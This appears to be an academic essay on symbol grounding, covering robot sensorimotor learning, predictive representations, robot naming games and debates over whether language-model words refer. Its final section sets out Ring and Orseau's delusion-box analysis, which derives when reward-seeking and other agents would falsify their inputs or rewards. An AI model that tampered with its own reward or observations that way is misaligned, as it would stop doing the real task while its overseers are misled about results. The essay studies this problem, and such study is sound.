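- They assumed a world in which nothing moves unless the robot does, the robot stops the moment its motors do, and the motors have smooth, roughly linear effects on the sensors. The simulated sensors also had no noise.
- They supplied the operations for building features, such as finding a local minimum, and chose ones that suit a ring of distance sensors.
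- They supplied templates for control laws, and the agent filled in the numbers.

The method failed when a room did not suit these choices. In a room six metres long and half a metre wide, sensors on opposite sides of the ring often gave similar readings, so the agent needed four dimensions to arrange its sensors and concluded that it had three basic movements instead of two. In a circular room, it correctly identified turning and moving ahead. But a robot moving straight ahead beside a curved wall soon changes its distance from the wall, so no feature passed the test for control and the agent did not learn to follow walls.

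What the agent learned carried over to some other rooms. In a T-shaped room, it kept its model of the sensors and motors and only had to relearn its behaviours, which then worked in an empty rectangular room. The experiment suggests that general assumptions about smoothness and stillness can replace specific knowledge about sensors if the surroundings are varied enough and have the right shape. Animals start with more built-in structure than this agent. Pezzulo, Nuzzi and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI*, discuss grid cells, neurons that fire at regularly spaced locations and give an animal a coordinate system. These cells can be active before the animal has any experience of navigating, and movement then aligns the coordinate system with the surroundings.

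In *Learning from Uninterpreted Experience in the SSH*, Kuipers and his group later called the 1997 problem a "very restricted version" of the one they wanted to solve. Real sonar sensors make systematic errors, for example when sound bounces off a smooth surface at an angle. In *Bootstrap learning of foundational representations* (2006), Kuipers, Beeson and colleagues describe two advances. The first is a method that needs less built-in knowledge of control. In a simulated navigation task that took about 300 small movements, it learned larger actions and reached the goal with as few as nine of them. The second method recognises places, and they tested it on real sensor data. The robot grouped similar sensor images, used its map to work out which place each image came from, and then trained a better recogniser with those places as labels. The method reached 100% accuracy in two environments,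 one of them the main corridor of an office building.

### Counting the dimensions of space

Pierce and Kuipers assumed that sensors which give similar readings are close together. Philipona, O'Regan and Nadal dropped that assumption in *Is there something out there?* (2003), where a simulated organism worked out the dimension of the space around it even though its inputs and outputs were wired up arbitrarily. Their argument uses Poincaré's compensable changes. Let the observation be a function $\varphi(M, E)$ of the motor command $M$ and the state $E$ of the surroundings. A movement $dM$ compensates for a change $dE$ if

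$$\varphi(M + dM,\; E + dE) = \varphi(M, E).$$

If the sensor signals are scrambled without losing any information, every observation looks different, but observations that were equal before are still equal. The set of compensations therefore doesn't depend on the code the sensors use.

The agent can count these compensations. Suppose that small movements of the body can change the observation in $p$ independent ways, small changes in the surroundings can change it in $e$ ways, and the two together can change it in $b$ ways. If the body and the surroundings had entirely different effects, $b$ would equal $p + e$. Any effect that both can produce appears twice in that sum, so the number of shared effects is

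$$d = p + e - b,$$

as the Neurorobotics Project's *Inferring Space from Sensorimotor Dependencies*, which documents a reimplementation of the 2003 method, also gives it. Each shared effect is one that the surroundings can cause and the body can cancel.

In *Perception of the structure of the physical world*, Philipona, O'Regan and colleagues tested a more robust version on a simulated rat's head with two eyes, two ears and eight whiskers. A random code spread the signals from the head's 90 receptors over 300 inputs. 300 outputs controlled 16 quantities: six for the position and orientation of the head, and five for each eye. Its surroundings consisted of nine light sources.

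The algorithm found $p = 14$, because the pupil and eyelids of each eye have the same effect, which is to change the amount of light that gets in. It found $e = 27$, since each of the nine lights can move in three directions, and $b = 35$. This gives

$$d = 14 + 27 - 35 = 6.$$

A rigid object in three-dimensional space can move in six independent ways, by sliding along three axes and rotating about three. On a flat surface, it could move in only three. The algorithm also found motor commands that moved the whole head rigidly, whereas random commands moved the head and eyes without coordination. The algorithm could not yet separate sliding from rotating.

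Two features of the simulation helped. First, the surroundings stayed still while the algorithm measured $p$, and the motor command stayed constant while it measured $e$, so the agent never had to work out which of the two was changing. Second, the lights moved but never changed in brightness. An organism can compensate for a brighter light by partly closing its eyes, according to the Neurorobotics Project's documentation. If all nine lights could have brightened together, $e$ would have been 28 and $b$ would still have been 35, so the method would have counted seven. The method counts everything the agent can compensate for, so its result matches the movements of space only if the agent can compensate for nothing else.

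*Space as an Invention of Active Agents* applies the same idea to whole displacements. Its simulated agent scans the scene by moving a small retina around inside its body, jumps to a new position, and scans again. It then matches each retina position before the jump with the position after the jump that gives the same light readings. The resulting function depends on the displacement but not on the scene, so a function learned from a circle of lights also works for a square, a triangle or a star. The agent can use these functions to check whether a shape stretched during the jump, because no displacement fully accounts for a stretched shape.

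The paper also describes an agent that lives in a world of sounds and develops the same kind of function for shifts in pitch. It concludes that our own idea of space might be a construct that simplifies our inputs, with no physical space behind it. The example does show that an agent could have this structure without living in space. But on externalist theories of content, the first agent's function would stand for displacements and the second's for changes of pitch, however similar the two functions are internally.

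### State as a set of predictions

Littman, Sutton and Singh (2002), in *Predictive Representations of State*, proposed that an agent could describe the present state of its world entirely by what would happen if it acted in various ways. They define a test as a sequence of actions and observations, $t = a_1 o_1 a_2 o_2 \ldots$. The prediction $P(t \mid h)$ is the probability that those observations will follow, in that order, if the agent takes those actions after history $h$. A predictive state representation is a list of predictions for a few chosen tests,

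$$p(h) = [P(t_1 \mid h), \ldots, P(t_q \mid h)],$$

that is enough to work out the prediction for every other test. In the linear version, each other prediction is a weighted sum of the numbers in the list. When the agent takes action $a$ and observes $o$, it updates each entry by the rule

$$P(t_i \mid hao) = \frac{P(a\,o\,t_i \mid h)}{P(a\,o \mid h)}.$$

The top and bottom of the fraction are themselves predictions for tests, so the agent can compute both from its current list.

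One example is a system with five positions in a row. The action "float", $f$, moves the system one place left or right with equal probability, except that it stays put if the move would take it past either end. The action "reset", $r$, sends it to the rightmost position. The observation is 1 if the agent resets when the system is already in the rightmost position, and 0 otherwise. Immediately after a reset, another reset is certain to give 1. The probability is 0.5 after one or two floats and 0.375 after three or four, and it falls towards 0.2 as the floats continue. A model that uses only a fixed number of recent steps cannot predict these probabilities exactly, because the last reset may have happened before those steps.

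Five tests are enough for a linear representation. The test $f0r0$, for instance, means "float and see 0, then reset and see 0". Their predictions are:

| Floats since the last reset | $f0$ | $r0$ | $f0r0$ | $f0f0r0$ | $f0f0f0r0$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.625 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.625 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.625 | 0.6875 |

After each float, most of the new list comes from moving old entries one column to the left. For example, the old prediction for $f0r0$ becomes the new prediction for $r0$. Only the last entry takes any calculation:

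$$P_{\text{new}}(f0f0f0r0) = 0.25\,P(f0) - 0.0625\,P(r0) + 0.75\,P(f0f0r0)$$

This gives $0.25 - 0 + 0.375 = 0.625$ for the first float and $0.25 - 0.03125 + 0.46875 = 0.6875$ for the second. (The published paper pairs the first two coefficients with the wrong tests. The pairing here reproduces the paper's sequence of probabilities.) The agent can make exact predictions without representing the five positions.

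The usual alternative is a model with hidden states, in which the agent keeps a probability for each position. Littman and colleagues prove that if a model with $n$ hidden states can describe an environment, a linear predictive representation with at most $n$ tests can too. A test's probabilities of success from each hidden state form a vector of $n$ numbers. At most $n$ tests can have linearly independent vectors, so every other test's vector is a weighted sum of those vectors, and the same weights give its prediction from the predictions for those tests. The theorem shows that such a representation exists, but Littman and colleagues left open how to learn one from experience.

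### Whether a thing is more than its appearances

In the slides *The Increasing Role of Sensorimotor Experience in AI*, Sutton argues that an agent can access the world only through experience, and that apart from reward, experience has meaning only through its relations to other experience. On this view, all of an agent's knowledge could be predictions about its own inputs. One advantage is that the agent could test this knowledge itself by taking the actions and observing what follows. The theorem also shows that these predictions could preserve everything useful for prediction, at least in environments with finitely many hidden states.

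The natural objection is that a cup is more than the images it produces. The belief that a cup is behind a cereal box seems to imply that the robot's camera will show a cup if the robot drives round the box. But if the lamp goes out or the camera breaks, that prediction fails even though the cup is still there. We would have to add the condition that the lamp and camera are working, but they are physical things too, so we would then have to translate claims about them into predictions.

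A defender can reply that beliefs don't have to be translated one at a time. The whole list of predictions can reflect the state of the cup, the lamp and the camera together, just as the five numbers in the table reflect the system's position, although no single number represents it. This reply works well for prediction, but less well for explaining what the agent's concepts are about. Suppose a wax apricot passes every test a robot can perform. The robot then makes the same predictions about it as about a real one, although a person who bit into it would notice the difference at once. The people who asked for an apricot care about this difference, but a goal that depends only on the robot's predictions cannot capture it.

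Predictions are also tied to particular sensors. If engineers give the robot a sensor for smell, its old predictions about camera images don't cover the new input. But an agent that believes there is fruit on the plate has a reason to expect the smell of fruit, if it knows what fruit smells like. So predictions about inputs may be all an agent needs to anticipate those inputs, but people usually want its concepts and goals to be about more than its inputs.

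### Objects as explanations

Kuipers's later work treats an object as something the agent infers to explain its observations. Modayil and Kuipers (2008), in *The initial development of object knowledge by a learning robot*, used a physical robot with a laser that measures the distance to obstacles at every degree. The robot builds a grid map, assuming the world is static, and marks the cells it is confident are empty. If the laser later detects something in one of those cells, the reading conflicts with the static map. The robot groups such readings when they fall within half a metre of each other, assumes that a single object caused each group, and follows the group over time.

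The robot then looks for properties of the object that stay the same. The distance to an object changes as the robot moves, but the shape of a rigid object does not, so the robot uses shape to sort objects into classes. It also learns actions that reliably change an object's properties, and records when each one works. Modayil and Kuipers tested this knowledge by giving the robot tasks such as recognising a yoga ball and moving a recycling bin to a chosen place.

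The robot also mistakenly merged two people into one object when they walked close together. When they separated, it assigned the merged object to the person on the right and created a new object for the other. The assumption that one thing caused the laser readings can be wrong in a way that a list of past readings cannot, because the assumption implies where later readings should appear.

Kuipers and colleagues argue, against critics such as Searle, that a robot which learns concepts from its own experience has the foundation for "original intentionality", meaning aboutness that does not come from a programmer. The robot in their experiment does have a causal connection to the objects it tracks, and nobody labelled them for it. But its designers gave it the grid map and the method for grouping readings, and chose which properties it would measure. Taddeo and Floridi would probably count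 these as outside help. Searle's answer to the robot version of the Chinese room would also apply here. The experiment is better evidence against the narrower claim that a robot needs people to tell it which things are objects.

### Separating self-caused from world-caused input

The 1997 robot could attribute every change to its own movements, because nothing else in the room moved. Animals can't do this, because things around them also move. Pezzulo and colleagues describe a solution found in many species, including fairly simple ones. When the brain sends a command to the muscles, it also sends the sensory systems a copy of that command or a prediction of its sensory effects. Neuroscientists call this signal an efference copy or corollary discharge. The brain uses it to weaken or cancel the input the movement causes, so the remaining input is more likely to come from outside events.

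A robot could do the same by subtraction. Suppose it turns its camera 10 degrees to the right and predicts that the image of a cup will shift 10 degrees to the left. If the image shifts by 12 degrees, the robot's own movement accounts for 10 of them. The other two may mean that the cup moved, that the motor turned the camera too far, or that the robot's model is wrong. One error isn't enough to tell which, but the robot can repeat the turn to see whether the error comes back, another test that only an agent able to act can carry out.

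According to Pezzulo and colleagues, the same mechanism may contribute to the sense of being in control of one's actions. When it breaks down, people may not recognise effects they caused, or may take responsibility for events they did not cause. The review notes that animals learn by acting, whereas most current robots, including those that follow spoken instructions, learn mainly from data that people selected. Pezzulo and colleagues say it is unclear whether this passive training will reach a fundamental limit, and they allow that both ways of learning may lead to similar representations of some domains, such as space.

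An agent would need to know more than which inputs it caused to keep its goal directed at the world. For example, a robot causes its camera image both when it puts a real apricot on a plate and when it holds a photograph of one up to the lens.

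## How words are connected to sensors and motors

A robot that tracks a yoga ball has an internal state for the ball but no word for it. People usually give agents goals in words, such as "put an apricot on the plate", so a robot has to connect "apricot" to something its camera can detect and its arm can move. Some researchers have robots base their words on what they sense. Others start with a model that has learned words from text and add cameras and motors later, if at all.

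### Naming games

Luc Steels, a Belgian AI researcher, had robots invent their own words. In a typical game, two robots from a larger population look at the same few objects, each through its own camera:

- One robot, the speaker, picks an object and looks for a category that sets it apart from the others, such as a range of colours. If it has no suitable category, it makes one.
- The speaker says the word it associates most strongly with that category, or invents a word if it has none.
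- The other robot, the hearer, applies its own category for that word to its own camera image and points at the object that fits.
- If the hearer is right, both robots strengthen the link between word and category and weaken competing links. If the hearer is wrong or doesn't know the word, the speaker points at the object and the hearer adjusts its links.

After many games between different pairs, the population settles on a shared vocabulary. In 2008, Steels declared the symbol grounding problem solved because the robots had themselves developed both the words and, for each word, a procedure for deciding from sensor data whether it applied.

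A word in these games can be wrong, because the hearer can point at the wrong object. The two robots' cameras also view each object from different angles, so a word that works for both robots cannot stand for one pattern of pixels. This helps with the distality problem but does not fully solve it, because two robots would give a realistic wax apricot the same name as a real one and count the game as a success.

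It is less clear that the robots' meanings came without human help. *The Embodied Crossmodal Self Forms Language and Interaction*, a review of language learning in robots, points out that Steels and Martin Loetzsch hardcoded the robots' vision and cognitive system for their naming game. The designers also chose the rules, and so decided what counted as success. This would violate Taddeo and Floridi's condition, but Müller's objection to their own robot suggests that no solution could meet such a strict condition. Steels's robots did at least agree on words without learning any from people.

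### Reference inherited from writers

A large language model starts with text instead of sensors and motors. It splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each as a list of numbers called a vector. Training adjusts the model to give the actual next token a higher probability. The model resembles Harnad's learner with the Chinese dictionary, except that it learns from much of what people have written.

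Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that a language model trained only on text cannot learn meaning. In their thought experiment, two castaways on separate islands exchange messages through an underwater cable. An octopus taps the cable, learns the patterns in the messages, and eventually cuts the cable and answers the messages itself. It has never seen a coconut, so its messages about coconuts seem to mean something only to the castaways.

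Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, argue that a model's vectors can refer to things in the world without a person to interpret them, though they do not claim that the models understand anything. Drawing on functional theories of content, they say that an internal state must carry information about a thing, and that training must have selected the state because it carries that information.

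They meet the first condition with an argument about testimony. People write about a world they perceive and act in, so their texts carry information about it. A model trained on those texts has only an indirect link to uranium, but so do most people, who can talk about enriched uranium without ever having been near it.

The second condition is harder to meet, because predicting the next token seems to concern only text. Coelho Mollo and Millière point to the further training that turns a raw model into a chatbot. In their simplified example, judges read two answers to the same question and choose the more truthful one. Training then makes the chosen answer more probable and the other less probable. Because the truth of an answer depends on how the world is, this training favours internal states that track the world. A model that still makes false statements can meet the condition, just as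 a damaged heart still has the function of pumping blood.

The philosopher Jumbly Grindrod finds it odd that such a marginal procedure could determine whether the models' outputs refer to anything, when the models owe most of their abilities to earlier training. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that whether a system's outputs refer to anything is separate from how impressive they are. Simple animals have states that refer to things, and a complex system might have none.

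Cojocariu (2023) raises a more serious objection in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*. A frog whose fly detector misfires goes hungry, whereas a language model's states survive if people approve of its answers, so in Cojocariu's view the model's training gets its connection to the world from the raters. Like the observer with the button in the apricot example, the raters may approve a false answer they believe is true. The simplified example avoids this by having judges who rank by truth alone, but real judges can do that only as far as they know the truth. Preference training does give a model's states a standard outside the text, but that standard may be the raters' opinion. The argument is stronger when the standard is something other than opinion, such as whether a program runs or crashes.

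Coelho Mollo and Millière also argue, more tentatively, that predicting text can sometimes be enough for grounding. Any situation can be described in many ways, so a model can predict text more efficiently by tracking the situation itself. Their example is Othello-GPT, a network trained only to predict moves in transcripts of Othello games. Researchers found that its internal activity encoded each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty". When they changed a square's encoding from "yours" to "mine", the network's predictions changed to fit the altered board. However, a list of Othello moves fully determines the position on the board, while no list of sentences determines whether there is an apricot on a plate. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that games are a special case and expect the argument to hold only in limited domains.

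### The thousand words that need a body

In *Vector Grounding?* (2023), Harnad replied to an early version of their argument. He agrees that most words can get their meaning through other words, as "zebra" did in his earlier example, and estimates that someone with about 1,000 grounded words could learn the rest of a dictionary from definitions. But the learner must ground those 1,000 words directly, which for Harnad means being able to recognise and handle the things they name. A person born blind can learn about colour from sighted people because they have grounded other words through touch, hearing and movement. A model trained on text alone has no grounded words to start from. He thinks a language model that was also an autonomous robot would have a chance of grounding its words.

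Coelho Mollo and Millière answer that linking the word "dog" to an image of a dog only connects one internal state to another, and does not explain what connects the image to dogs. They distinguish this sensorimotor grounding from referential grounding, which connects an internal state to the thing it represents. They also name three other senses of "grounding": relational grounding between words, communicative grounding between speakers, and epistemic grounding in a store of facts. They argue that only referential grounding solves Harnad's problem.

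Harnad's test, however, requires the system to pick out and handle real dogs, not just images of them. He asks what a system can do, while Coelho Mollo and Millière ask what its states refer to. A model could inherit a word that refers to apricots and still be unable to find an apricot on a plate. Harnad's test is therefore more useful for an agent that has to act on the word.

### Borrowed grounding

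Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, argue that language models bypass the grounding problem by using text that people have already grounded. They describe two routes from a person's question $h$ to a set of statements about the world. On the human route, the person consults reliable texts and interprets them. On the other, the person prompts a model and interprets its output. The model's answer is sound if

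$$P_{\text{AI}}(h) \subseteq P_{\text{human}}(h),$$

which means that it contains nothing a well-informed person could not have drawn from the texts. People also have a third, direct connection to the world through experience, and the model's route never includes it. On this view, a model learns that people say Paris is the capital of France, but not that Paris is the capital of France. If some of its states do track the world, they do so only because its human sources did.

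The uranium example is a partial answer, because people also depend on others to determine what many of their words refer to. Floridi and colleagues can respond, as Harnad does, that people have first-hand experience of at least some things.

Their formalism adds less than it seems to. The soundness test compares a model's answers with texts, not with the world. In one of their examples, a customer service chatbot at the payments company Klarna gave a user correct Python code. They count this as a failure because nothing in the company's documents supported the answer. By the same test, a falsehood that appears in every reliable source would count as sound. Their diagram also assumes, rather than shows, that the model has no experience.

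Floridi and colleagues extend the argument to systems with cameras, and even to robots, arguing that these process image files and sensor data instead of experiencing the world. But people also work from signals, such as those from the retina, so some further difference must explain why this disqualifies only robots. They say the difference is that people have experience, which turns a question about reference into one about consciousness. They acknowledge that philosophers disagree over whether a rich enough connection through sensors and motors could ever count as grounding.

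### Whether language models have the problem at all

Gubelmann (2024) argues in *Pragmatic Norms Are All You Need* that language models have no grounding problem to solve or bypass. Gubelmann traces the problem to the computational theory of mind, which holds that thinking consists of manipulating symbols in an inner language, but sees no good reason to think language models work this way. In Gubelmann's view, the problem arises for ordinary words only on questionable theories of meaning. If a word's meaning instead lies in how people use it under shared norms, a system that uses the word properly needs no further grounding.

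Floridi and colleagues reply that taking part in a practice differs from being a tool that others use in it. A participant can give reasons, make commitments and answer for mistakes. When Air Canada's chatbot invented a refund policy, the airline had to pay. *The outputs of LLMs are meaningless* makes the related objection that the same expression can express many different things, and language models lack the intentions that determine which one a speaker expresses.

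Gubelmann's view of meaning as use may be right about conversation, but it leaves more to explain in robots. Using the word "apricot" properly includes fetching an apricot when someone asks for one. A robot can do that only if something inside it connects the word to its camera and its arm, and a theory of meaning as use still has to explain that connection.

### Where a network links a word to a scene

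Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models*, looked for such a connection inside networks they trained from scratch on transcripts of conversations with young children. The transcripts included notes on what was happening at the time. The researchers gave each word two unrelated codes, one for the notes and one for speech, so the networks started with no link between "book" in the notes and "book" in speech.

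In one test, the scene reads "child asked for a new book" and the child then says "I love this". If the network has learned the link, "book" should be a likelier next word than it would be if the scene had mentioned a toy. For a word $v$, Wu and colleagues measured

$$G(v) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{P(v_{\text{said}} \mid c, v_{\text{scene}})}{P(v_{\text{said}} \mid c, u_{\text{scene}})}\right],$$

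where $c$ is the rest of the context and $u$ is some other object. They tested 100 common nouns in ten contexts each, with the other 99 nouns as comparisons, and repeated the training from five random starting points.

The gain grew steadily in transformers, the usual design for language models, and in Mamba-2, a newer alternative. It hardly appeared in LSTMs, an older design that compresses its past input into a fixed-size memory. At first, the largest gains were for words that often occurred in both speech and scene. This correlation later weakened while the gain kept growing, so the networks had learned more than which words occur together.

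The link depended on a few attention heads, the parts of a transformer that carry information from one position in the text to another. Late in training, about seven heads in a 12-layer network carried information from the object in the scene to the position just before the spoken word. Most of these heads were in the middle layers. Wu and colleagues measured the network's surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave the correct word. Surprisal was 4.77 normally, 5.62 with those heads switched off, and 4.76 with the same number of random heads switched off.

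They repeated the experiment with photographs, which a vision network trained without any text converted into input. For the mismatched cases, an image generator repainted the object. The gain was smaller, but switching off about 34 heads raised surprisal from 7.69 to 8.96, while switching off random heads raised it to 8.11.

These interventions are good evidence that the network uses the scene to choose the word. In the main experiment, however, the scene is a written description, so the heads connect one symbol to another, and Wu and colleagues accept that this can be seen as a study of how symbols bind together. The photographs extend the link to camera images, but they cannot show that the word "book" is connected to books themselves, because the network received only pictures of them.

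### What text preserves of the senses

If sensing matters to concepts, models trained without it should have different concepts from people. *Symbols and grounding in large language models* (2023) proposes comparing the representations of models trained with and without grounding, and argues that if they don't measurably differ, there is little reason to claim that grounding matters.

Much of the evidence relies on the Lancaster norms, in which 3,500 people rated how strongly 39,707 English words relate to the senses and to action. Six scales cover perception, including sensations from inside the body, and five cover parts of the body, such as the hand or foot. Xu and colleagues, whose study first appeared as *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023), compared human and model ratings of about 4,400 words on these scales and on others such as emotion. The models' ratings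 were close to people's on emotion and other non-sensory qualities, less close on the senses, and least close on action. Models that had also learned from images did better on scales related to vision, but more sensory training did not improve results proportionally. The 2023 version suggests that partial access to the senses might be enough for human-like concepts.

Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025), in *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, value this kind of study because it helps separate what people learn through language from what they learn through the senses. People always learn from both together, but researchers can train a model on text alone.

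A low score may mean that a model lacks the information, or only that it fails to use it when asked for a rating. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* reports that training models on some of the human ratings can substantially improve their performance. In *Words that make SENSE*, Gupta, Mintz and Thomason (2026) did not ask models for ratings. Instead, they trained simple predictors to estimate the 11 human ratings from the vectors that three text-trained systems assign to 34,110 words and phrases. On words held back from training, the predictors had a mean squared error between 0.015 and 0.020 on scales from 0 to 1, compared with 0.028 for always guessing the average rating. By this measure, the vectors account for between 29% and 46% of the variation in human ratings. Errors were lowest for taste and smell, which Gupta and colleagues take as a sign that text captures these senses well.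 These errors may also be low because few words relate to taste or smell, so a low guess is usually right.

Gupta and colleagues then generated nonsense words, such as "crilollering", which their predictor associated with hearing. They showed 281 students seven such words at a time and asked which three best fitted a given sense or part of the body. The students' choices correlated significantly with the predictions for six of the 11 scales, most strongly for sensations inside the body (0.73) and hearing (0.69). The correlations for touch and smell were not significant. Students linked the letter group "tion" to inner sensations, but it is also a common ending for abstract nouns, so some of the agreement may come from familiar word endings and not from the senses.

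Rating words is also an unusual task. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) repeated two experiments in which people list the properties a concept brings to mind, and gave the same task to 21 language models. It found that people and models differ greatly and consistently in how they ground abstract concepts, even though models rate emotional qualities much as people do. It also found features related to the senses, inner states and social life inside two of Google's Gemma 3 models, which again suggests that models have more information of this kind than they use.

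All these experiments test knowledge that people can put into words. A model that rates "lavender" as strongly related to smell has learned something true about lavender, but could not recognise its smell if engineers attached an odour sensor.

### From an instruction to a movement

One way to give a language model a body is to attach it to a robot that already has skills. Google's SayCan did this in 2022. The language model estimated how useful each skill, such as "pick up the sponge", would be for carrying out an instruction. A separate program, trained on the robot's experience, estimated from the camera image whether the skill would succeed. The robot chose the skill with the highest product:

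$$P(\text{skill is useful} \mid \text{instruction}) \times P(\text{skill succeeds} \mid \text{current state}).$$

The second factor stopped the robot from trying to pick up a sponge that wasn't there. But the language model never learned from what the robot did. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that connecting the model to a robot didn't change what its words referred to.

In 2023, Google's RT-2 combined language, vision and movement in one network, a design now called a vision-language-action model. Engineers started with a model trained on images and text, then trained it further on records of robots at work. The model takes a camera image and an instruction and outputs a string of tokens, as a chatbot does, but these tokens are numbers that specify how far to move and rotate the arm and how wide to open the gripper. Each quantity has 256 possible values. The robot makes the movement,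 takes a new image and repeats the process.

Newer systems include Google's Gemini Robotics and Physical Intelligence's π series. The first π model starts with random numbers and refines them into a short sequence of smooth motor commands, rather than choosing movements one token at a time. Such models take in images, instructions and proprioceptive signals, which give the positions of the robot's own joints. In a later post on their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière treat these systems as the most interesting new cases. Their reason is that training keeps some of the systems' internal states because those states help choose actions "that make the world come out a certain way".

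How far this holds depends on the training. RT-2 learned by copying recorded demonstrations, so training rewarded it for reproducing the recorded movement, whether or not the apricot ended up on the plate. The connection to success came from the people who gave the demonstrations and chose which to keep, much as a text model's connection to the world comes from writers and raters. A robot that learns from the results of its own attempts has a more direct connection, although someone or something still has to judge whether each attempt succeeded.

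On this account, adding pictures does not ensure that a model's words refer to things in the world either. Coelho Mollo and Millière doubt that the words in CLIP do, because CLIP is trained only to match photographs with captions. It succeeds whenever it finds the right match, and nothing in its training depends on the world beyond the photograph and the caption.

### Whether intelligence needs a body

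Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, separate two ideas that often go together, embodiment (presence in physical space) and grounding (giving symbols consistent meanings based on things in a reality outside the symbols). They define intelligence as motivation, the ability to predict, an understanding of causes, and learning from experience. They argue that an agent can have all four without a body, but that it needs grounding for every one except prediction.

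Ma and Narayanan give the example of a language model that lives on the internet, keeps notes in files and writes its own tools. A person asks it to earn a certain amount of money in a fixed time. It could look for websites that pay for code fixes, sell small programs, compare the returns and expand whatever works best. A human helper transfers money and passes identity checks, but only on the agent's instructions. The example makes it plausible that an agent can learn causes and pursue goals in a digital environment, though this agent still depends on a person with a body for whatever it cannot do online. Ma and Narayanan also concede that physical intuition may require a body, but argue that intelligence does not require physical intuition. Anyone who considers physical intuition part of intelligence will reject their conclusion that intelligence does not require a body.

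In *Embodied GPT-5.1*, Spinelli and Martins (2026) used GPT-5.1, which they describe as trained only on text and images, to control a small physical robot on wheels. At each step, the model received a new camera image, together with all the earlier images and its own earlier reasoning, and chose to drive forwards, reverse or turn. It found and touched a toy penguin in four of five attempts. In the other attempt, the robot got stuck against a table leg, which it had no touch sensor to detect. When told to knock the penguin over, the model succeeded in two of five attempts, found the penguin but failed to topple it in one, and never found it in the other two.

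In one run, the robot drove forward until the penguin left the picture, and the model correctly inferred that the penguin was now to the left. In another, the robot hit the penguin, backed away to see whether it had fallen, and hit it again. But the model once mistook a second, distant penguin for the first and pursued that one instead. Ten attempts are too few to establish a success rate, and the model dates from November 2025, so its failures are weak evidence about today's best systems. The successes show that a model can acquire some physical intuition without having a body during training, but not that it could do so without cameras, since it learned from photographs people had taken.

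The claim that intelligence requires grounding is harder to defend. Ma and Narayanan argue that motivation requires an agent to rank states as better or worse, and that symbols alone provide no ranking. But the recycling robot that values each firing of its can detector has a complete ranking. It could also predict, understand causes and learn from experience, and so have all four properties while its goal concerns only a signal. Ma and Narayanan could reply that the detector is outside the robot's symbols and is therefore part of the world. But then any agent with an input would have a grounded goal, even a robot that does not value cans.

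## Why goals defined on inputs can be met without changing the world

The recycling robot that values each firing of its can detector has no reason to collect cans if it can set off the detector more easily some other way. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau studied the most extreme case, in which an agent can rewrite anything it observes, and asked which goals would lead it to deceive itself.

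### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau start from AIXI, Hutter's idealised reinforcement learner. They divide the agent's surroundings into two parts. The inner environment is the world as people normally think of it. The delusion box is any mechanism that lets the agent change its inputs before they arrive. If the inner environment produces the observation $o^e_t$ at step $t$, the agent receives

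$$o_t = d_t(o^e_t).$$

The agent chooses the function $d_t$ as part of its action, $a_t = \langle d_t, a^e_t \rangle$, where $a^e_t$ is what it does in the inner environment. At first, the delusion box passes on every observation unchanged. Later, the agent can choose a function that alters one detail, or one that ignores the inner environment and returns the same picture at every step. A robot could do the latter crudely by holding a photograph up to its own camera.

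The agent does not know at the start that its actions have these two parts. Ring and Orseau assume that it has explored enough to think a box probably exists, and work out how four different agents would use the box. Each agent has a utility function defined on its history and chooses the action with the highest expected utility, summed over future steps. In the table, $\rho(h)$ is the total prior probability of all environments that fit the history $h$.

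| Agent | Utility at each step | Steps that count |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | the reward in the latest observation, from 0 to 1 | the next $m$ steps, equally |
| Goal-seeking | 1 at the moment its observations satisfy the goal, which can happen only once, and 0 otherwise | all future steps, with the weight halving at each one |
| Prediction-seeking | 1 if it predicted the latest observation correctly, and 0 otherwise | the next $m$ steps, equally |
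| Knowledge-seeking | $-\rho(h)$, which rises as the history rules out more environments | only the step $m$ steps ahead |

### Which goals lead to self-deception

The reward-seeking agent's reward is part of its observation, so it can program the box to replace every reward with 1. Let $p$ be the probability it gives to the existence of a box, and let $r$ be the average reward per step that it expects if there is a box and it leaves the box alone. Using the box earns 1 per step if the box exists. Even if the attempt earns nothing when there is no box, the expected reward is at least $p$. Without the box, the agent can expect $r$ if the box exists and at most 1 if it doesn't, so its expected reward is at most

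$$p\,r + (1 - p) = 1 - p(1 - r).$$

The agent will therefore use the box, at the latest, when

$$p > 1 - p(1 - r), \quad\text{which rearranges to}\quad p > \frac{1}{2 - r}.$$

For $r = 0.5$, the threshold is $1/1.5$, or two thirds. For $r = 0.9$ it rises to about 0.91, so an agent doing well by honest means needs to be more confident. These figures are upper limits, because the comparison combines the worst case for using the box with the best case for leaving it alone. If the agent expected a reward of 0.5 without using the box, whether or not the box existed, any $p$ above one half would be enough.

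A goal-seeking agent may need even less confidence. Suppose the shortest sequence of observations that satisfies its goal has $n$ steps, but producing those observations without the box takes $l$ steps. Because the weight halves at each step, faking the sequence is worth at least $p \cdot 2^{-n}$, and producing it without the box is worth at most $2^{-l}$. The agent uses the box once $p > 2^{n-l}$. If the route without the box is ten steps longer, a probability of about one in a thousand is enough.

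The prediction-seeking agent gains utility each time it correctly predicts its next observation. It makes many errors while learning the regularities of a complex world, but almost none when it observes a constant picture. So once it assigns more than half its probability to environments that contain a box, it programs the box to output something easy to predict.

The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to overwrite their observations, which blinds them to the world, but the reward-seeking agent can falsify its reward and leave the rest of its observation intact. Ring and Orseau compare it to a person on drugs who can still reason and see what is going on.

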